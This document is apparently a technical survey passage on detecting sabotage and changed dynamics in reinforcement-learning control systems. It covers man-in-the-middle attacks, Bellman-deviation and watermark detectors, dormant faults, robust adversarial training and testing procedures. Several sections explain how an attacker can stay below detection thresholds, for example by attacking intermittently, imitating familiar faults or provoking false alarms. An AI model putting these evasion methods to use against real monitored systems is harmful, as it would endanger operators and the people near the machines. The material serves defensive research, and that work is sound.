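A detector compares what happened with what normally happens, so it can find a difference but not identify the cause. Danesh and Fern list mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors as reasons for a change after deployment. Any of these could produce the same prediction errors as sabotage. An observation attack could too, since a false sensor reading also differs from the model's forecast. A second, independent sensor can help separate false readings from changed dynamics, but not accidents from attacks.

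A detector with several learned models can help the operator find what changed. If the latest data fit the model from an earlier joint failure, the operator knows what to inspect first. But an attacker could imitate a familiar fault. None of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid or mislead it. Such an attacker might set off alarms on purpose until the operator raised the threshold.

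The absence of an alarm does not prove that the environment is safe. If someone tampered with the environment before the operator recorded the baseline, the detector treats the altered environment as normal. An attacker who controls the log can also feed the detector ordinary data while the real environment changes.

An alarm's timing is often its most useful clue. In a CUSUM test, the last reading before the alarm at which the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the environment changed. The operator can compare that time with maintenance records, software updates and access logs.

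## Probing for changes that monitoring cannot see

A detector that reads the agent's log can miss a change completely if an attacker is writing the log or if the change lies in something the policy never uses. Better statistics don't help if the log looks exactly as it would without the change. The defender then needs knowledge that the attacker lacks, or has to act in a way that reveals the change.

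### An attacker between the agent and its machine

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker takes over the connection between a controller and its machine. They send the machine their own commands and send the controller false readings that look normal. This combines an attack on actions with an attack on observations.

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three ways to produce the false readings. The attacker can replay a recording of normal operation, simulate the machine using complete knowledge of it, or learn how the machine behaves by watching the commands and readings for a while, then simulate it.

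A perfect simulation is undetectable, as Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out, because the false readings then follow the same probabilities as real ones. For an imperfect simulation of a linear system, they calculate how long detection takes. If a single number describes the machine's state, each step provides on average

(attacker's error)² × (mean square of the false readings) / (2 × noise variance)

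of evidence, where the error is in the attacker's estimate of how strongly one state influences the next. The expected time to detection is about ln(1/δ) divided by this amount, where δ is the tolerated probability of a wrong decision. With an error of 0.1, readings whose mean square is four times the noise variance, and a δ of 0.001, detection takes about 345 steps. An attacker who halves the error gets about 1,380 steps. The controller can shorten the delay by making larger movements, but that costs energy.

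### Bellman deviation detection

This calculation assumes that the controller knows the machine's dynamics. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for agents that have only learned Q-values. Every time the agent takes action a in state s, the test calculates

Q(s, a) − [r + γV(s′)],

which is the value the agent predicted minus the value it received. The received value consists of the reward r and the discounted estimate for the reported next state s′. The test averages these gaps separately for each state and action, and drops averages based on too few visits. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values.

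The alarm level allows for errors in the agent's own value estimates. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the Q-value of an action may be wrong by up to 0.5. The estimated value of the next state may also be wrong by up to 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45. Without an attack, the average gap therefore settles at 0.95 or less.

An attack adds a drift to this gap. The drift is the difference between the value that the action would really bring on average and the value that the attacker's imitation brings. The agent's own errors can hide up to 0.95 of it, and the remainder must still exceed the alarm level of 0.95. Detection is therefore guaranteed only if the drift is greater than

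2(1 + γ)ε = 1.9.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value at γ = 0.9 is 10, so 1.9 is a large error. Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 8 or to one worth 0, with the same immediate reward. The attacker could misjudge the probability of the better outcome by 26 percentage points, and the error still might not trigger an alarm.

### Who has learned the system better

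Rani and Franceschetti call this requirement the information-advantage condition, because it compares the attacker's errors with the agent's. On the bridge, the reward for a crossing is 10 or −10, with a standard deviation of about 4.36 when the crossing probability is 0.95. A robot that has learned from 400 crossings typically misjudges the bridge's value by 4.36/√400, or about 0.22, and an attacker who has watched 100 crossings by about 0.44. Because there are no later steps to discount, the condition requires the attacker's error to be more than twice the robot's. These errors are right at that limit, so to meet the condition the robot needs about four times as many crossings as the attacker has seen.

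In longer tasks, the agent also needs more learning time relative to the attacker. The required ratio is proportional to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and 3,610 at γ = 0.9. The experiment that supports the theory used γ = 0.4, where the agent can gain an advantage much more easily, and an environment with 11 states in a row and three actions. Rani and Franceschetti ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, and the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as predicted.

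Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the controller knows more about the machine than the attacker does, because it has usually operated the machine for much longer than the attacker has watched it. A frozen policy may lose this advantage, because the errors in its Q-values stay the same while those of an attacker who keeps watching shrink. An operator could keep improving a separate set of Q-values for the detector, but only from data that the attacker has not falsified.

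### Gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee has to hold for any policy the agent follows, so it uses the smallest drift over all states and actions. If the attacker imitates even one state and action exactly, the smallest drift is zero and the guarantee disappears, because the agent might spend all its time there. The alarm needs only one large average, so the test can still detect the attack through another action if the agent takes that action often enough and the drift there is above 1.9.

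An imitation can also produce false next states without causing any drift, if those states have the same value as the real ones. This test cannot detect such an error, but a detector that predicts the next state could.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that starting an attack late does not change the result in the long run, because attacked visits eventually outnumber the earlier ones. But with a drift of 3.8, attacked visits must make up more than half of all visits before the alarm is certain. If the test has already averaged 10,000 normal visits to a state and action, it may need another 10,000 under attack. Averaging only recent visits, or resetting the total as CUSUM does, would shorten this delay but make the evidence noisier.

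For intermittent attacks, the condition becomes

(share of time under attack) × drift > 2(1 + γ)ε.

If an attacker is active 25% of the time, detection is guaranteed only when the drift exceeds 7.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, the drift cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee never covers an attacker who is active less than 19% of the time. Attacks on a few well-chosen steps, which did great damage in the experiments on timing, are active far less often than that.

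All these results are asymptotic: they describe what happens as the number of visits grows without limit. They don't give a detection delay or a false-alarm rate for a log of a given length. The attacker controls the real machine in the meantime, and an alarm that comes after a crash is useless. Rani and Franceschetti allow reward noise with infinite variance, which makes the theorem more general, but averages of such noise can take a very long time to settle.

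The operator also needs a value for ε. Overestimating it avoids false alarms but means that drift must be larger to be detected. A reliable bound is rarely available for Q-values in a neural network, and Rani and Franceschetti leave agents that use them to future work.

### Watermarking the commands

The defender can also create information that the attacker doesn't have. In watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to each command and checks whether the sensor readings show the machine's response to it. If an attacker replays earlier readings, they show the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

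Suppose the watermark shifts a robot arm by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the controller's ordinary prediction error is also 1 mm. In normal operation, the squared error averages 1 mm². During a replay, the recording contains the old watermark and lacks the new one. Each mismatch adds 1 mm², so the average rises to 3 mm². *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) derives this result, assuming that the recording comes from similar conditions and the response is approximately linear.

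The test used a simulated robot arm that relied on a camera to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. One neural network compressed each image to 64 numbers, and a second predicted how those numbers would change after the watermarked commands. Without a watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replay attacks. With a watermark, it caught 29 of them after they began, at a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it had already raised an alarm before the attack began.

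The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 attack-free runs, compared with none without the watermark. An operator who stopped the robot at every alarm would interrupt about one normal task in five. Other persistent disturbances also make watermark tests less accurate, according to *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019).

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but moves the machine further from its intended path. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the detector indicated a possible attack. In an emulation of a Siemens machine-tool controller, raising the cap on the watermark's strength from 0.5 to 1 cut the average detection delay from 17.9 steps to about 1, although the delays at the lower cap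 varied greatly between training runs. Raising the cap further to 4 did not speed up detection, and it made the average deviation from the intended path 15 times as large. On a physical stepper motor, the detector identified a replay with certainty within five samples.

Watermarking works only if the attacker cannot see the signal. An attacker who reads the commands on their way to the machine can feed them into a simulation to produce false readings that contain the right response to the signal. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore suggest using an added signal instead to make the dynamics harder to learn while the attacker is still watching. They show that a suitable signal lowers the attacker's chance of remaining undetected.

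### Changes in something the policy never uses

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calls a change dormant if it leaves the probabilities of the current policy's trajectories the same. Even an accurate log can't reveal such a change. The paper's main example is a motor that has lost strength. If a healthy motor delivers the full command and a damaged one delivers 35% of it, both respond the same way to a command of zero. A robot that never uses this motor can't discover the damage until a new task requires the motor.

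For a dormant change, the divergence in the formula for CUSUM's detection delay is zero, so no amount of data is enough to detect it. A change that the policy rarely encounters is nearly as hard to find. CUSUM needs 21 crossings to detect the weakened bridge. A robot that normally takes the detour collects them in 420 trips if it crosses the bridge once in 20 trips, and in 21,000 if it crosses once in 1,000. An attacker who wants to prepare a future failure can therefore tamper with parts of the environment that the agent is not using yet.

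### How test pulses reveal a dormant change

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes a method that sends short test pulses to one motor at a time:

1. It predicts how the robot will move if the motor is healthy, and how it will move if the motor has only 35% of its strength.
2. It sends the pulse and measures how far the actual movement departs from the healthy prediction in the direction that the fault would cause.
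3. It sorts the result into one of five categories and updates the probability that each motor is faulty.
4. It chooses the next pulse by weighing how much it should reduce the risk to future tasks against the cost of the pulse.

The size of the response also indicates how much strength is left. If a pulse moves a healthy joint by 10 mm, a movement of 5 mm suggests that half the strength remains. The method uses this estimate only when the result's category is more likely under a fault than under normal operation, so that random noise doesn't produce a confident estimate of damage.

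The main experiment used six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused motor dropped to 35% strength at an unknown time. The robot could send a test pulse every five rounds, enough for roughly three to seven tests before it received a new task. The alarm was set for a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole trial. The table shows how often each approach detected the fault. "Best alternative" is the highest rate among six other ways of choosing tests.

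| Robot | Motors that might be faulty | Random tests | Best alternative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Half Cheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |

Detection was almost certain with one or two possible faulty motors but poor with 16, because there were too few tests to try every motor. In a separate experiment on four of the robots, the detection rate rose from 19.8% with two tests to 47.5% with four and 68.9% with six. An operator of a complex machine therefore can't expect a handful of tests to rule out a fault.

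The tests also helped the robots compensate for the damage. The researchers scored how closely a robot could follow the movements its new tasks required, with a maximum score of 1. On four robots, the new method scored 0.906 without collecting more data after detecting the damage, while no alternative exceeded 0.770. With up to two extra runs to measure the damage, the new method scored 0.940 and the alternatives at most 0.799. The advantage was largest for severe faults. In other simulated machines, it disappeared for mild faults, whose effects were hard to distinguish from noise.

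### The cost and risk of testing a live system

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* deducts 0.01 points per test step, or 0.08 for an eight-step pulse. This deduction is an assumed value and doesn't account for accidents. Each test also began from a saved simulator state, whereas a physical robot has to move into a suitable position first and deal with any consequences afterwards.

Crossing the bridge would be a dangerous way to find the damage, since twenty-one crossings at p = 0.7 lead to about six falls. Pressing on the planks from the bank would be safer, just as a brief pulse is safer than running a motor at full power. Some of the simulated tests used pulses that pushed in one direction and then equally in the other, which limits how far the machine ends up from where it started.

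Stronger pulses bring diminishing returns. On three robots, increasing the pulse strength from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the average error in estimated motor strength from 0.258 to 0.193 and raised the score on changed tasks from 0.889 to 0.925. A further increase to 0.35 reduced the error to 0.178 but raised the score only to 0.926. An operator can therefore look for the weakest pulse that still gives a useful estimate.

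Even a small random movement may be unacceptable near people. Parameshwaran and colleagues trained their watermark with a penalty for bringing the robot too close to the human arm, but they note that this does not guarantee safety. A delay of 1.23 seconds is also long for a moving robot. In a separate test with the watermark but no automatic stop, replay attacks brought the robot within 3 cm of the arm in 20 of 30 runs.

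*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* tested for a single fault that stayed in place, and warns that its results may not apply to adversarial changes. A saboteur who can tell when a test is coming could repair the planks just before it and loosen them again afterwards. Tests that resemble ordinary operation and run at random times would make this harder.

Unusual actions may also help against an attacker who imitates the environment. In Rani and Franceschetti's model, the attacker learns only by watching, so it has no data on actions that the agent hasn't taken and treats every next state as equally likely for them. An agent that learned the value of such an action before the attacker began watching could save it to use later as a test. Nobody appears to have tried this, and each use would give the attacker data for a better imitation.

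## Training and testing policies against an environment that keeps changing

Monitoring and test pulses take time to reveal a change, and the policy has to keep working in the meantime. Engineers can prepare the policy by changing the environment during training.

### Training as a game

Robust reinforcement learning treats training as a game between an agent and an adversary. The agent picks a policy to maximise its return. The adversary picks the transition dynamics that make the return as low as possible, but only from a set that the engineers have fixed in advance. An MDP with such a set is a robust MDP, and its Bellman equation for the best policy contains a minimum as well as a maximum:

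V(s) = max over actions a of min over allowed P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Suppose the bridge's allowed set contains every crossing probability from 0.7 to 0.95. If the robot crosses, the adversary picks 0.7 and the crossing is worth 4. The detour is worth 6 whatever the adversary does, so it is the robust choice. When nobody attacks, crossing is worth 9, which is 3 more than the detour. When the planks are loose, the detour is worth 2 more than crossing, so always taking the detour is better on average only if the planks are loose on more than 60% of trips.

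Domain randomization instead draws the dynamics at random from the same range and maximises the average return. The average crossing probability between 0.7 and 0.95 is 0.825, which makes the bridge worth 6.5. A robot trained this way learns to cross, the opposite of what it learns under the other method, and it gets only 4 when a saboteur sets p to 0.7.

### One round of training

For a simulated robot, the allowed set is usually a range of physical parameters, such as the mass of a limb. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe a training loop in which the agent and the adversary are both neural networks. At each time step:

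1. The agent observes the state and chooses an action.
2. The adversary observes the state, the action and the current parameters, and picks new parameters.
3. The simulator calculates the next state using the new parameters.
4. The program stores the transition in a replay buffer, along with the old and new parameters.
5. The program draws a batch of stored transitions and updates both networks, the agent's to raise the return and the adversary's to lower it.

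Suppose a pendulum is leaning to the right, and the agent that has to balance it pushes gently to the left. The adversary may learn to make the pendulum heavier at that moment, so the push is too weak. The agent then learns to push earlier or harder, and the adversary looks for another weakness. After training, the engineers discard the adversary and keep the agent's policy, which has been trained only against the attacks this adversary found.

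### Limiting the adversary's speed

Most theory on robust MDPs assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses the dynamics independently for every state and action. This makes the worst case easier to calculate because each step has its own minimum, but it also lets the adversary make a pendulum heavy at one step and light at the next. An agent that prepares for such impossible changes gives up reward for no benefit.

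Zouitine and colleagues instead describe the whole environment with one list of parameters, ψ, and limit how far it can move per step:

‖ψ at step t + 1 − ψ at step t‖ ≤ L.

In the bridge example, suppose the saboteur can lower p by at most 0.01 before each trip, starting from 0.95. If the saboteur lowers it by the full 0.01 every time, p stays above 0.8 for the first 14 trips. Even then, a robot that crosses 14 times and then switches to the detour earns 21 points more than one that always takes the detour. If the robot can also measure p before each trip, it can keep crossing for as long as nobody attacks, so it loses no points by being cautious.

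But this works only if the starting value is reliable. If a saboteur began 25 trips earlier, p has already fallen to 0.7, and the speed limit no longer protects the robot.

Zouitine and colleagues trained three kinds of agent. The first observed the true parameters, the second observed the previous state and action as clues to the parameters, and the third observed only the current state. They proved that computing the best robust policy converges when the agent observes the parameters. The proof does not cover the other two kinds of agent, because the danger in a state depends on parameters they cannot observe.

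The tests used five simulated walking or running robots, each with three variable parameters on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit L was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. To test each frozen policy, the researchers trained a new speed-limited adversary against it for 5 million steps. They also tried 1,000 combinations of parameter values, each held fixed throughout an episode.

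The table shows scores averaged over the five robots and ten random seeds. A score of 0 matches TD3, a standard algorithm, and a score of 1 matches M2TD3, a robust version whose adversary has no limit on how fast it can change the environment.

| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
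| M2TD3 with speed limit, current state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, true parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Against a slow adversary, the speed limit nearly tripled the improvement over standard training. It also greatly improved average performance, so the agents were less cautious than those of M2TD3. The results for the worst fixed parameters are mixed. The score of 1.02 suggests that the speed limit does not hurt performance there, but the same method scored −0.06 on the four-legged Ant robot, no better than standard training. An agent trained against slow changes may therefore be unprepared for a large change that an attacker makes before the episode begins.

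The speed-limited agents also did better than the standard methods when parameters moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the training limit. But random movements partly cancel out, so this is weak evidence of how the agents would do against a fast attacker who pushes the parameters in one direction.

Slow changes can still do great harm. For agents that cannot observe the parameters, Zouitine and colleagues prove that the worst-case return changes by at most

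γL_P / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ)

per step, where L_P limits the change in the transition probabilities per step and L_r limits the change in the rewards. With γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.0001 and fixed rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.99 out of a possible 100. After about 100 steps, the bound no longer rules out a complete loss of the return.

### Why a slower attack can do more harm

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limited how quickly attacks on observations and actions could change, but not how quickly physical parameters could change. Each perturbation had a size of at most ε, and successive perturbations could usually differ by at most ε/5. At that limit, an attacker pushing as hard as possible to the left needed at least ten steps to push equally hard to the right.

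A tester should try several limits on how fast perturbations can change, because the attacker with the most freedom may not find the most harmful attack. Liang and colleagues attacked WocaR-PPO, an agent already trained to be robust against false observations. It did badly when successive perturbations could differ by at most 0.02, and its performance improved as they loosened this limit. Loosening the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack, because every attack allowed under the tighter limit is still available. But attackers have to find their attacks by learning, and Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit left fewer attacks to search through. They also suggest that a steady push in one direction makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance than pushes from alternating sides.

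Their defence, GRAD, addresses another weakness of adversarial training. Suppose there are two equally good bridges, and the saboteur can loosen only one of them before each trip. A robot trained against a saboteur who loosens the left bridge learns to use the right one. The next saboteur loosens the right bridge, the robot switches back to the left, and the cycle repeats. If the robot instead picks a bridge at random, it averages (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 whichever bridge is loose, which is more than the detour's 6. This works only if the saboteur has to choose a bridge before seeing the robot's choice.

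GRAD searches for such mixtures by keeping every policy it has trained. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of all earlier adversaries, and a new adversary against a mixture of all earlier agents. It then recalculates the best mixture for each side. Training over several rounds takes a lot of computing time.

In tests on five simulated robots, GRAD achieved an average reward 45% higher than the strongest alternative under speed-limited observation attacks. Attacks on actions are more relevant to changed dynamics. On the humanoid robot, GRAD was 17% ahead under ordinary action attacks and 40% ahead under speed-limited ones. Liang and colleagues trained each agent with ten seeds and reported the one with the median result, so these figures don't show how badly an agent from an unlucky training run could perform.

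### Attacks that speed up

An attacker may also start gently and speed up. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied false observations under a step limit that grows during the attack:

new limit = old limit + α × size of the last perturbation.

If the limit starts at 0.01 and α is 0.1, an observation can be wrong by 0.10 after six steps, compared with 0.06 under a constant limit. A separate cap still bounds the total error.

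Xu and colleagues trained agents to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low, for example by driving fast without leaving a safe zone. During training, a network estimates the highest future cost that any permitted false observation could cause, and the agent has to keep this estimate below a threshold. Two more constraints limit how strongly rewards at different times are correlated and how abruptly the spread of rewards can change. Xu and colleagues intend these two constraints to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

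The table shows the average safety cost under the growing attack.

| Task | No robust training | Trained with random noise | Trained against a cost-raising attacker | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circular path | 75.44 | 72.80 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball, straight run | 241.54 | 140.37 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car, circular path | 2.72 | 38.42 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car, straight run | 30.78 | 34.52 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

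Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduced the safety cost by up to 190.77 times. That figure compares TCRL's cost of 0.18 on the last task with 34.52 for the worst alternative, while the best alternative had a cost of 0.36. TCRL's advantage is more convincing on the two ball tasks. However, under an ordinary cost-raising attack without a speed limit, the agent trained against that attack had a lower safety cost than TCRL on all four tasks.

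TCRL also earned more reward under the growing attack than without any attack, with its reward rising from 760 to 900 on the car's straight run. The attacker was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with less weight on the cost. Since the cost rose by only 0.18, the attacker would have done better by not changing the observations. The attack was therefore far from the worst case for this agent, and a better attacker might do much more damage.

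### Changes made before the episode starts

An attacker may be able to rearrange a room before a robot arrives, but not afterwards. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied this kind of attack in Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. One policy controlled both characters. Before the game began, the attacker could make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each change had to be possible in normal play.

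The attacker knew the agent's network and used it to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. In some kitchens, this lowered the agent's score almost to zero. The agent could still reach everything it needed, but it had not learned how to act when an onion was in an unfamiliar place.

An agent that never serves soup in the altered kitchen gets no reward to learn from, which is a problem for ordinary adversarial training. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore begins with supervised learning that trains the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original. The agent then continues with reinforcement learning in a mixture of original, randomly altered and deliberately altered kitchens.

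The table shows scores averaged over six kitchens. RADIAL is a defence against very small changes to observations. "Varied starts" means training from the same mixture of kitchens without the supervised stage.

| Training method | No change | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
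| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random objects alone cut the score of ordinarily trained agents by 88%, so most of the damage did not require a skilled attacker. Training with varied starts prevented much of this loss, and the supervised stage helped further on average. Against chosen objects, the full method scored clearly higher than varied starts in two kitchens, about the same in two and lower in two. An engineer could therefore begin with varied starts, which are simpler, and add the supervised stage if the agent still fails to earn any reward in altered environments.

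### Choosing between policies during deployment

Robust training produces a policy that is equally cautious whether or not anyone attacks. Another approach is to prepare several policies and let the agent choose between them during deployment. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, ICLR 2024) does this by adjusting the probability of using each policy according to the rewards that policy earns. GRAD also produces several policies, but it fixes these probabilities before deployment.

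One study of attacks on observations shows that an agent cannot in general adapt efficiently if it has to search a continuous range of policies while under attack. Its method therefore trains a small, finite set of policies in advance and leaves out any policy that others match or beat under every attack.

On the bridge, the set would contain crossing and taking the detour. When nobody attacks, the robot soon settles on crossing and avoids most of the reward lost to caution. When the planks loosen, a robot with a learning rate of 0.1 makes nine crossings before it switches to the detour. Those crossings give an average reward of 4, which is 2 less than the detour gives. A saboteur who repeatedly repairs and loosens the planks could exploit this delay. Like any agent that adapts, the robot also needs reliable rewards.

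### How cheaply an attacker can control a learner

An agent that keeps learning after deployment isn't limited to a prepared set of policies, but an attacker can exploit this flexibility. Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker that tampers only when the agent strays from the attacker's target policy. Their upper bound on the number of tampered steps grows with the agent's regret. With UCRL, for example, regret over T steps can grow in proportion to log T when one policy is clearly best. The number of tampered steps then grows no faster than log T, and the agent follows the target policy on almost all other steps.

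Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or take a detour, and in T trips it tries the route that seems worse 20 × ln T times, which is about 276 times in a million trips. A toll collector who loosens the bridge's planks for those 276 crossings, and repairs them afterwards, keeps the robot on the detour for the other 999,724 trips. The bridge is sound for anyone else, and the robot loses about 3 million points by avoiding it.

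This result requires a toll collector who knows which route the robot has chosen before it crosses, can act every time, and can make a large enough change to keep the bridge ranked below the detour. The robot also has to treat all its data as coming from one unchanging environment.

A corruption-robust learner drops that last assumption. Suppose the robot allows for up to 100 tampered crossings. It abandons the bridge only if its average reward would still be below 6 after it replaced its 100 worst crossings with safe ones. The toll collector cannot drive it away from a sound bridge with 100 tampered crossings or fewer. This protection has a cost when the bridge really is weak. If p is 0.7, the robot's corrected average after n crossings is about

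4 + 20 × 100 / n,

so it takes 1,000 crossings to fall to 6. The robot loses 2 on each of them compared with the detour, or 2,000 points altogether. If it allowed for twice as many tampered crossings, it would lose twice as much.

Lykouris and colleagues' bound on regret multiplies the number of corrupted episodes, C, by the square root of the number of episodes, T. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* improves the relationship to

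√T + C,

where C is the total amount of corruption. Both formulas leave out logarithms and factors that depend on the task. With a million episodes and C = 1,000, the product is a million and the sum is only 2,000. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C in the worst case.

These guarantees compare the learner with the best policy for the uncorrupted environment. They are useful only if C is much smaller than T. An attacker who corrupts 5% of episodes can still cause a loss that grows in proportion to T. If the toll collector leaves the planks loose permanently, every episode counts as corrupted and the guarantees are useless, although the detour is then the right choice. The improved bound also assumes that the true dynamics are among the models the learner considers, which an engineer can rarely confirm for a neural network.

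### How robust current methods are

Published defences usually come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms through the same 220 altered conditions, including changes in gravity, body shape, motor strength and friction. They trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and scored them on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task.

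On average, the robust methods were 10.3 points ahead under the mildest changes and 5.1 points ahead under the most severe. The range of training conditions may partly explain the smaller lead. On the walking and running tasks, the agents with domain randomization trained at 90% to 110% of normal gravity and motor strength. The mildest tests were at the ends of that range, while the most severe were at 60% and 140%.

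Methods did not always do best against the kind of change they were designed for. ATLA-SA, which trains against false observations, also did best of the methods compared when actions were altered. But it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard algorithm it builds on, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of change, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal scores.

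Most of these tests hold the altered setting constant during an episode. On the one-legged Hopper, the library also includes three schedules that vary over time:

- motor strength that falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps;
- motor strength that cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps;
- a push of 60 newtons that lasts 12 steps and recurs every 250 steps.

These schedules do not depend on what the agent does. The library's adaptive attacks alter observations or actions, and its main results are averages. The library is good for ruling out weak methods, but a policy that does well in it could still fail against an adversary who chooses each physical change in response to the agent.

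### A test procedure

Of the 66 cybersecurity papers in *SoK*, 36 dealt with change over time only partly or not at all. The other 30 handled it adequately or had no such change to handle.

A test should begin with a grid of scheduled changes. Each row of the table gives three settings for one property of an attack on the bridge.

| Property | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Size | p falls to 0.85, 0.75 or 0.7 |
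| Speed | The change takes one trip, 25 trips or 250 trips |
| Start | Before the first trip, halfway through the test, or when the robot first carries something valuable |
| Frequency | The planks are loose on every trip, every second trip or every tenth trip |

Testing 20 separately trained policies for 20 episodes on each of the 81 combinations would take 32,400 episodes, which is feasible in most simulators. For longer tasks, scores for critical moments can help testers choose when to start the changes. At least some settings should lie outside the range used in training, since results inside it are weak evidence of how policies handle unfamiliar changes. The order of events within a step needs testing as well. In one of *SoK*'s experiments, a network defender scored −17.2 (0 is the best possible score) when it moved before the attacker, as it had in training, and −72.7 when the attacker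 moved first.

**Attacks tailored to the defence.** The tester should then freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, as Zouitine and colleagues did. The adversary should have access to the policy and any detector that monitors it, and should lose reward whenever it sets off an alarm. The tester should repeat the training under different speed limits. If the agent does better under attack than without one, as happened with TCRL, the adversary has not learned well enough. The same is true if the agent does better when a limit on the attacker is loosened, as happened with WocaR-PPO. In either case, the tester needs a stronger adversary before drawing conclusions about the policy.

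**Worst cases.** Averages can hide the failures that an attacker would look for. *SoK* trained some network defenders against an attacker who heads straight for the critical server, some against an attacker who tries to take over the whole network on the way, and some against both. The table gives the defenders' average scores.

| Trained against | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on wandering attacker | Tested on a mixture |
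|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

Against an attacker who can choose a strategy, the defender trained only against the direct attacker would score −104.1, compared with −79.2 for the one trained against both attackers. By this measure, training against the wandering attacker alone was just as good as training against both. On the mixture, the defender trained only against the direct attacker seems almost as good as the one trained against both.

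*SoK* recommends at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. If one run in ten produces a policy with a serious weakness, the chance of getting at least one such policy is only 41% with five runs, but 88% with 20 and 99.5% with 50.

For each trained policy, the tester should record the score without an attack and the lowest average score under any attack. The lowest of 81 averages will be misleadingly low, because some are low by chance, so the tester should repeat the worst setting with new episodes and report that result. The report should include results for the worst policy as well as the typical one, since an operator usually deploys a single policy, which may be a weak one.

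Safety results need to be reported separately from success rates. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, two robot arms each opened a drawer with a success rate of about 99.6%, but one stayed within its safety limit for joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

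## Recovering after a change has been found

Some changes will cause even a well-tested policy to fail. After an alarm, the operator has to decide what the agent should do next, often without knowing what has changed or whether someone changed it on purpose.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or fall back to a simple safe policy | A wrong action could do serious harm | The task is left undone or takes longer |
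| Keep learning as before | The change is mild and most old data are still valid | Outdated data slow the agent down |
| Discard old data | The change is severe | The agent may lose data it still needs |
| Reset the model | The network has lost plasticity | Performance drops while the model relearns |
| Switch to a stored policy | Familiar conditions have returned | No stored policy may fit a new change |

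If the bridge has been weakened, the detour is a good fallback because it still earns 6 per trip and the robot can take it while someone inspects the planks. A robot arm can usually stop, but a drone in mid-air needs a fallback that can land it. The fallback also has to work in the changed environment, so the detour is useless if the saboteur has blocked it too.

### Discarding data or resetting the model

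Yang compared three of these responses on the simulated two-legged walker. The agent, DreamerV3, trained for 150,000 frames under normal conditions. Yang then copied it and suddenly either doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength.

One copy continued training. Another kept only the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored transitions. The third copy reset the parts of its world model that make predictions, but kept its policy and its encoder, the network that compresses observations. The table shows the mean return over three runs.

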